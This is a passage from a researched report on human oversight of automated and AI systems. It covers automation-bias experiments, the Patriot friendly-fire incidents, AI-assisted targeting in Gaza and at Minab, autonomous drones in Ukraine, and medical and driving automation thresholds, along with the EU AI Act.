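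Two experiments more closely resemble targeting decisions. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, briefly showed 558 people images marked as enemies or civilians and asked them to identify one and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. They could not look at the image again, so deferring to a second opinion was understandable, even though the robot's random answers gave them no useful information.

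In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, first alone and then with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least knowledge of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that a short introductory course could make overseers worse. But the sample did not consist of soldiers, and participants faced no consequences for a wrong answer.

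Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants, and found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. When people outperformed the AI on their own, however, the combination tended to beat both. This suggests that human review is most likely to help on tasks that people still do better than the machine.

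The rates in these experiments should not be applied directly to a targeting cell or a ward. Experimenters plant many errors to measure the response, whereas a real reviewer may see hundreds of correct proposals between mistakes, which usually makes the mistakes harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

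### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies objects on radar and can fire either on an operator's order or automatically. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) reviewed its use in the invasion of Iraq. The coalition deployed about 60 Patriot batteries, which faced nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so few real threats, even a low false-alarm rate was dangerous. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks.

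On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as a radar-homing missile. The battery sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, which cut the crew off from the wider air picture. The software's criteria covered radar-homing missiles found anywhere in the world, whether or not Iraq had them. The US Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the software, but gave them little practice in recognising false alarms.

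A day later, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April another battery received a report of an incoming ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the missile did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to a ready state, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired two missiles without any further order. They hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

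The first crew decided to fire, while the second crew's system fired by itself. Both crews relied on a classification they had no good way to check, and they knew that hesitating over a real missile could kill them. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one in practice. The task force recommended more operator involvement, better identification of friendly aircraft, and a better shared air picture. More involvement alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down was already making the decision to fire.

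### Approvals in Gaza

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham of *+972 Magazine* published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender, a system that rated how likely individual Palestinians in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. The officers said that after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the army allowed strikes on the homes of low-ranking militants, which required far more names than analysts could produce by hand. Staff checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's results and found about 90 per cent correct, and about two weeks into the war commanders approved the system for general use. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

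One officer reported spending about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, with no requirement to examine the underlying intelligence. The officers also described numerical limits on civilian deaths per strike.

The Israeli military disputed this in a statement to the *Guardian*. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and complies with further internal restrictions.

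No outsider has been able to compare these accounts with the army's records. Both could be partly true, since the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. On the officers' account, the check could catch hardly any of the likely mistakes. It would stop a strike if Lavender had picked a woman, but not if it had picked a male police officer, a militant's male relative or a man who had inherited a militant's phone.

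The pace of review was also a choice. One person spending twenty seconds on each of the 37,000 names would need about 206 hours. At twenty minutes each, the review would take about 12,300 hours, which sixty analysts working forty-hour weeks could finish in just over five weeks. If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The building had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, but satellite images show that this had changed long before the strike. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the school was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the site gained public entrances, painted walls and a sports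 field. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*).

The death toll remains uncertain. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 168. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school was the intended point of impact and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the base next door explained the damage. Amnesty International also found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound.

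The evidence points to the United States. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the adjacent base that day, and no other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. The US government has not accepted responsibility. But Lotz (2026) reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. The White House rejected the mission's findings. In late October the Pentagon had still not published its own investigation.

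#### What officials have told reporters

Accounts of how the school became a target rest mostly on unnamed officials. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency's entry still labeled the building as military, and Central Command officers reportedly drew up coordinates from it without checking that it was current. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, relaying the *Washington Post*, reports that hundreds of new locations were added to possible target lists in the weeks before the war, which left reviewers with much more to check.

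The site then went into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar, human intelligence and other data so that staff can select and rank targets and match them with weapons. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude help to search and summarise documents (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). According to Torpey's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, officials said Maven recommended the school site as a target for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours.

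The same officials said that some staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why they thought it would. CNN's sources, as reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said instead that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different software or different people. A working alert might have saved the school in the first account, where reviewers relied on a warning that never came, but in the second the reviewers had a working alert and a reason to override it.

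Officials would normally have rechecked the targets in the last day or two before the strike. Military experts told Albergotti that anyone who noticed an anomaly could have asked for software to compare new images with old ones, but it is not known whether anyone did. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people worked in parallel and had selected fixed targets in advance, but Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for confirmation.

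Whether AI is to blame depends on which failure one means. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) in March thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and suspected a common human error. Albergotti's sources agreed, and he argues that an AI comparison of satellite images, or a simple internet search, could have prevented the strike. Later reports described over-trust in Maven. Both explanations could be true, since people created the wrong label and failed to update it, and others may then have checked it less carefully because the software returned it as a recommendation.

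The details also matter legally. Just Security argued in the spring that a mistake caused by old data would probably not be a war crime, because nobody in the chain seemed to know that the building was a school. The UN mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States knew of a substantial risk that the target was civilian, acted recklessly, and so committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission's reading is easier to defend if officials did dismiss repeated warnings about old intelligence.

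#### What Palantir and Anthropic have said

Torpey reports that Palantir told Bloomberg it is not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software caused the error. A person familiar with Palantir's work said the company has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these have already caught some anomalies.

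Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. He added that the use of Claude did not violate the company's policies because a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the officials who spoke to the *New York Times* said it helps identify points of interest and does not directly create targets.

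The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final decision. If so, there was a human in the loop at Minab, but it is unclear whether that person's approval could have changed anything. According to published accounts, the person had little time, no civilian-harm specialist to consult, and a label from the same outdated source that the software used. Information on the public internet would have exposed the error. Nobody has reported whether anyone in the chain felt able to refuse.

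Maven's role has since grown. The Pentagon made it a permanent programme in March, and it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Each extra target needs someone to check it, but the reported cuts left fewer people to do so.

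### Ukraine and the loss of contact

At Minab, someone could probably have stopped the strike before launch. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts off all contact with a weapon in its last seconds. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) saw the Minab strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

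A small attack drone normally sends video by radio to a pilot, who steers it into the target. The signal weakens as the drone drops behind trees or buildings, and jammers near the target can drown it out. Watling and Reynolds, researchers at Britain's Royal United Services Institute, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, largely because of electronic warfare. In 2025 the institute estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of these small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

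Developers responded with software that takes over at the end of the flight. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows its image and flies into it even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported that autonomous navigation raised success rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These are field estimates rather than controlled test results, but a gain anywhere near that size explains why armies want the software.

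In this arrangement the pilot has still chosen a particular target. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone locked on from 500 metres away reaches it in about 18 seconds. If someone climbs out with their hands up during that time, or the software switches to a similar vehicle nearby, the pilot can intervene only while the link works. In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported that the Ukrainian company behind another drone, the Saker Scout, had used it on a small scale to find and attack targets on its own. If the link fails while such a drone is searching, no person will have seen the target it attacks.

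Requiring a device to abort whenever it loses contact works well for a medical pump, which can stop and sound an alarm. In war, the same rule would let an enemy defeat every drone by jamming it, so commanders have a strong reason to reject the rule or switch it off. Fibre-optic cable has worked better. Both armies now fly drones that unroll a thin cable behind them, which jammers cannot affect, so the pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, but it shows that whether a drone loses contact depends partly on its design.

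Fast connections do not help if one person has too many drones to watch. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units were using software that lets several drones coordinate an attack and decide among themselves when each should strike. A mission that would otherwise take nine people needed three, which leaves less human attention for each drone.

### Can supervision on the loop be repaired?

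The case against on-the-loop supervision is that it depends on something people do badly. A supervisor must stay alert through long periods in which nothing goes wrong, then notice a rare failure, understand it and intervene before it takes effect. In war, an opponent is also trying to cut the supervisor's link to the system and shorten the time available to intervene. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do the oversight that most of the policies call for. He also warned that such policies can lend legitimacy to faulty systems.

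Studies of attention suggest that a machine that is dependable almost all the time is particularly hard to supervise. Norman Mackworth (1948) had air force cadets watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 per cent in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. They detected about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, but 82 per cent when it varied.

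The opposing view is that these are failures of particular jobs, and that better design, training and staffing can fix them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's use of Patriot with the US Navy's use of Aegis, a ship-based air-defence system, and attributes differences in how crews rely on automation partly to training and doctrine. The Navy's approach has also failed. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed all 290 people on board, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing.

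Researchers have tested several remedies, with mixed results:

| Remedy | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Show the machine's reasoning and predicted outcomes | Mercado and colleagues (2016): people chose plans for uncrewed vehicles, with an agent that was wrong three times in eight | Better decisions, with no increase in response time or workload |
| Make people think before they see or accept advice | Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021): 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals | Less reliance on wrong advice, but people liked these designs least |
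| Let trainees experience failures | Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008): 24 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system | More checking, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis |
| Hand the task back for a while | Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996): people took over monitoring from the automation for ten minutes | Better detection of later failures |
| Hold people responsible for accuracy | Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000): students in a flight simulation | Fewer errors of both kinds |

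These results show that on-the-loop supervision can work, but not that it works in combat. Most of the tests lasted an hour or two and used civilians, and none combined fatigue, fear, an enemy trying to deceive the system and hundreds of decisions a day. Recommending training without specifying what kind is also too vague. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on AI and still followed wrong advice, whereas Bahner and colleagues' students checked more after seeing the aid fail.

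Keeping a supervisor attentive doesn't help if the supervisor has no time to act or no communication link to the system. If a missile will arrive in ten seconds and a person needs fifteen to understand the display, training might make the person fast enough, but if it will arrive in three, the decision has to come earlier. A commander can make it in advance by limiting where, when and against what the system may fire. For the Patriot batteries, that could have meant turning off automatic fire in areas where nearly all the traffic was friendly, although this would have slowed the response to real missiles.

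Central Command has responded to Minab by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The new check could help if it uses current images and public records, which would provide the independent information that the reviewers lacked. If it uses the same databases, it will repeat their errors. Officers may also come to rely on it as some apparently relied on Maven. Nobody has published how many wrong targets it catches or misses.

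Airports test screeners with software that inserts false images of weapons into real X-ray scans and records whether the screener notices. A military could test its reviewers the same way by placing known errors, such as a clinic with an outdated military label, in the queue of proposed targets. It would need to remove any approved errors before they reached a weapon. The share of errors that reviewers refused would directly estimate how well approval works at the actual pace of operations. None of the published accounts of Maven or Lavender mentions such a test.

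## Thresholds in medicine and on the road

Civil regulators let some machines act without human approval even when a mistake could kill someone. They usually require tests before use and reports of failures afterwards, and often compare the machine's results with those of people doing the same job.

### Defibrillators

A defibrillator delivers an electric shock to stop a chaotic heart rhythm, such as ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart no longer pumps blood. Without treatment, the chance of survival falls by about 7 to 10 per cent a minute, so there is rarely time to fetch a doctor. The defibrillators in stations and offices therefore analyse the heart rhythm automatically to determine whether a shock is needed.

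On many models, a bystander must then press a button, which gives them a chance to make sure that nobody is touching the patient. This puts a human in the loop, but someone who can't read a heart trace can't tell whether the device has made a mistake.

Kerber and colleagues (1997), writing for the American Heart Association, proposed that these defibrillators should recommend a shock for more than 90 per cent of recordings of ventricular fibrillation and withhold one for more than 99 per cent of recordings of a normal rhythm. A lower target for fibrillation is easier to accept because the device rechecks the rhythm every couple of minutes, whereas a shock cannot be undone. They asked for at least 100 normal recordings. That is a small sample, since even a perfect score on 100 recordings is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an error rate of nearly 3 per cent.

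An implanted defibrillator acts with nobody else present. A cardiologist sets the heart rate at which it intervenes and how long it waits first, and later reviews the episodes it has recorded. Moss and colleagues (2012) tested these settings in a randomised trial of 1,500 patients. In one group, the device had conventional settings and treated heart rates of 170 beats per minute or more after a delay of up to 2.5 seconds. In a second group, it treated only rates of 200 or more. Over an average of 1.4 years, 20 per cent of the first group received treatment they did not need, compared with 4 per cent of the second. Death rates were 6.6 per cent in the first group and 3.2 per cent in the second.

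Doctors tested the threshold as they would test a drug, and the usual, lower setting did worse. It had seemed more cautious because it was less likely to miss a dangerous rhythm. There were few deaths (34 against 16), however, and the trial's main purpose was to count unnecessary treatments.

### Software that reads medical images

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, gained European certification in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a report only if it rates an image as normal with high confidence, and sends all other images to a radiologist. Oxipit says a hospital first runs the software on past images, then has staff check its reports before letting it work alone.

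Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested the software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, using specialist radiologists' readings as the reference. It would have cleared 130 images, including 10 that were abnormal, one of which showed something critical. The software flagged 99 per cent of the abnormal images. The radiologists who originally reported the X-rays had flagged 72 per cent, although radiologists sometimes leave out findings that they consider unimportant. With such a cautious threshold, radiologists would still have had to read more than 90 per cent of the images.

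A less cautious setting would save more work. In 2024 Plesner and colleagues tried several settings on another company's software, using X-rays from 1,961 patients. When they set it to catch 99.9 per cent of images with a notable finding, it could clear about a quarter of the normal ones. At 98 per cent, it could clear about half. They also tried a setting at which the software and the radiologists' reports each missed 158 images. Of these misses, 27 of the software's were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. A regulator that required only the same error rate as a human would therefore have accepted almost twice as many critical misses.

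In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous diagnostic system that analyses photographs of the retina in people with diabetes. The clinic refers those with a positive result to an eye specialist. Under targets set before the trial, the system had to detect at least 85 per cent of people with more than mild disease and correctly clear at least 82.5 per cent of the rest. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 patients and reported rates of 87.2 and 90.7 per cent. The system therefore missed about one in eight of the people it should have detected. That may be tolerable for a condition that usually develops slowly, when the patient is due for another test in a year, but it would not be for a suspected stroke.

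Other systems help doctors decide where to spend their time. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to a group in which software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. In the software group, one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists in the software group did 44 per cent fewer readings (61,248, compared with 109,692) and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 under standard reading. False alarms affected 1.5 per cent of women in the software group and 1.4 per cent in the other.

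Finding more cancers is not enough to prove a benefit, because some of them might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, many of which screening had missed. Gommers and colleagues (2026) counted 82 in the group with the software and 93 in the group without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and it did.

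The trial compared complete screening procedures, so the results include any automation bias among radiologists who saw the scores. It used one software product and fairly experienced radiologists in one part of Sweden. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial gives no direct evidence about removing the last human reader.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Three of them matter most for oversight:

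| Level | Who watches the road | What happens if the system cannot continue | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | The driver must take over at once | On the loop |
| 3 | The system | It requests a takeover and the driver must respond | Out of the loop in practice until the driver looks up |
| 4 | The system | It brings the car to a safe stop by itself | Out of the loop for each manoeuvre |

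Level 5 would work like Level 4 but on any road a person could drive.

At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver supervises. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers such driver assistance systems. Supervision failed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself with an operator behind the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it.

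The driver of a Level 3 car may look away from the road but must be ready to take back control. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres an hour, on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between opposing traffic. When the system reaches a situation it cannot handle, it must signal the driver to take over and continue to control the car in the meantime. It must strengthen the signal within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins to stop, no earlier than ten seconds after the first signal. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately.

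At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, normally the regulation's target maximum, takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. The system must therefore be able to drive for about half a kilometre without help after it calls the driver.

Ten seconds is enough time for most drivers to take over, but not all. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people take over an automated car in a simulator in non-emergency conditions. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading, but the slowest took more than 20 seconds in both conditions. When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself rather than rely on a handover.

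The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. If the car detects fewer than two signs of this, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning. If the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it requests a takeover. It also requests a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. These checks test whether the driver is awake and present, but not whether the driver understands the traffic.

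### Remote staff and safe stops

A Level 4 taxi has no driver, but Waymo, the largest American operator, says its cars can contact a remote employee for more information in unusual situations. Remote help is useful when a street is blocked but too slow for emergency braking.

If the car decides when to ask for help, a remote employee may never learn that its software has confidently mistaken a closed lane for an open one. The definitions of remote support are still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes a proposal to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention separately in new UN rules on automated driving, because the draft rules mention remote functions 19 times but define only remote termination.

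Stopping is usually the safest response when no person can help, but it can also cause harm. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the taxi pulled over as designed, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and said the company had misrepresented safety information.

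### Careful and competent drivers

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. This is consistent with the idea that people should not be held responsible for decisions they had no real chance to make.

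Regulation 157 uses almost the same phrase, "competent and careful human driver", and its guidance makes the standard concrete with models of an attentive driver in dangerous situations, such as another car cutting in. A tester can vary the speed and distance of that car and calculate whether the model driver would brake in time. If so, a system that crashes in the same situation has fallen short of the human standard. The models cover only a few kinds of situation, and manufacturers have to supply other evidence for the rest.

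In June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the draft behind them required these systems to at least match a competent and careful human driver. Under the proposed technical regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer needs a company-wide system for managing safety. It must also provide results from simulations, test tracks and real roads, along with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them and report on them.

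A related regulation, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95 per cent, or about 3 crashes instead of 58.

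Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the federal government. The human figures come from police records in the same counties, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Police receive no report of about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so the analysts raise the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

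The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, which is hard to judge consistently. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in a period up to mid-2025. It concluded that the crash most clearly attributable to the company was arguably one in which a wheel came off, a mechanical failure rather than a driving error. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 with injuries, where human drivers would have had 169.

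An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general result. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles driven from 2021 through 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, Waymo had a higher rate than human drivers, but its own later figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they don't necessarily conflict.

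Deaths are too rare to support a separate conclusion. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the American average at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but the company says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

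The human benchmark is also less demanding than the one in British law. It includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, since nobody knows how many miles careful people drive. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's advantage over them would be 64 per cent instead of 82. Careful drivers would do better than Waymo only if their rate were below about 18 per cent of the average. On these figures, Waymo probably meets the British standard on the streets where it operates, but the data do not test this directly.

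### California's freeway ban

The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven too few miles on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280, another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action.

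Waymo said the incidents at the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. The order applied only to California, but Waymo also suspended freeway driving everywhere else. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California halt was the company's second on the state's freeways that year. The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

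It was reasonable for the DMV to act without waiting for a statistically reliable number of injuries, because a car that drives into a closed lane could kill a road worker, and cars running the same software may all make the same mistake. The DMV could also ban the cars from the roads where the fault had appeared, and leave them on city streets, where their record is good, without having to judge Waymo's driving as a whole.

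### The human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used in law enforcement and many medical devices. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

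Article 14 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but it does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch or when a person must approve an action in advance. This flexibility lets one rule cover both a diagnostic program and an implanted device. But a provider could comply on paper by adding a stop button and a warning about automation bias, neither of which proves that anyone would notice a wrong result. A regulator that wanted proof could ask for a test like the Swedish mammography trial, which measured how well the software and its overseers performed together.

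The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each verifier independently caught 60 per cent of false matches, the pair would miss 16 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for one person. The improvement will be smaller if both compare the same blurred photographs. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

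None of the Act applies to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the wording quoted by Verfassungsblog. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* justifies the military exclusion partly on the grounds that public international law governs military activity. Software that ranks targets for an air force therefore does not have to meet Article 14, although a hospital's triage software may. Most of the Act's requirements also do not apply directly to cars, because the EU regulates cars through its vehicle-approval laws.

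High-risk systems do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The rules for medical devices may change again because the European Commission (2025) has proposed amending the list of product laws that the Act uses to classify them.

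### What war lacks

These civil thresholds work because someone can count the outcomes. Swedish researchers could wait two years and see which women developed cancer after a clear mammogram, and American police record road injuries. Deaths in war are harder to count because investigators often cannot reach the site, and the two sides may disagree about whether a dead man was a fighter. The law also weighs civilian harm against military advantage, which has no agreed unit of measurement.

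War also lacks a reliable human baseline. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated nearly 150 airstrike sites in northern Iraq and found that about one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the US-led coalition acknowledged. Their sites may not represent the whole campaign, but even a much smaller discrepancy would make it impossible to say whether a new targeting system was better than the people it replaced. There is also no computer model of a reasonable commander to match the model driver in the UN regulation.

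Militaries can limit operating conditions to some extent. Phalanx fires at fast objects close to a warship, usually over open water, which is a narrower task than driving a taxi through San Francisco. But an enemy will try to change those conditions, and a weapon that performed well last month may do badly once the enemy has learned how it recognises targets. Most drivers are not trying to fool a Waymo, and a defibrillator has no opponent trying to disguise the heart rhythm it reads.

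Reporting is also weaker for weapons. Cruise lost its permits after regulators learned what its car had done, and Waymo lost access to California's freeways without having injured anyone in the incidents cited. No outside regulator can suspend a weapon, and armies usually investigate their own strikes and decide what to publish. Governments could improve reporting more easily than they could change the other conditions. They could record every engagement and let an independent inspector with security clearance compare the records with evidence from the ground. If the inspector also examined strikes planned without AI, the results would begin to provide the missing human baseline.

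## Human control of weapons: graded models, national policy and treaty talks

No outside regulator licenses weapons, so the rules on who must supervise them come from armies' own policies and from treaties. Much of the argument over those rules is about meaningful human control, the demand that people have enough understanding, time and power to determine a use of force and answer for it. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, brought the phrase into the debate with a series of papers starting in 2013. It wanted international law to require such control over each attack.

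Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, think the phrase "meaningful human control" caught on partly because it is vague. Governments could agree that people should control weapons even when they disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed the principle that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force must be retained", but they did not settle how much control that requires.

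### Five levels of control

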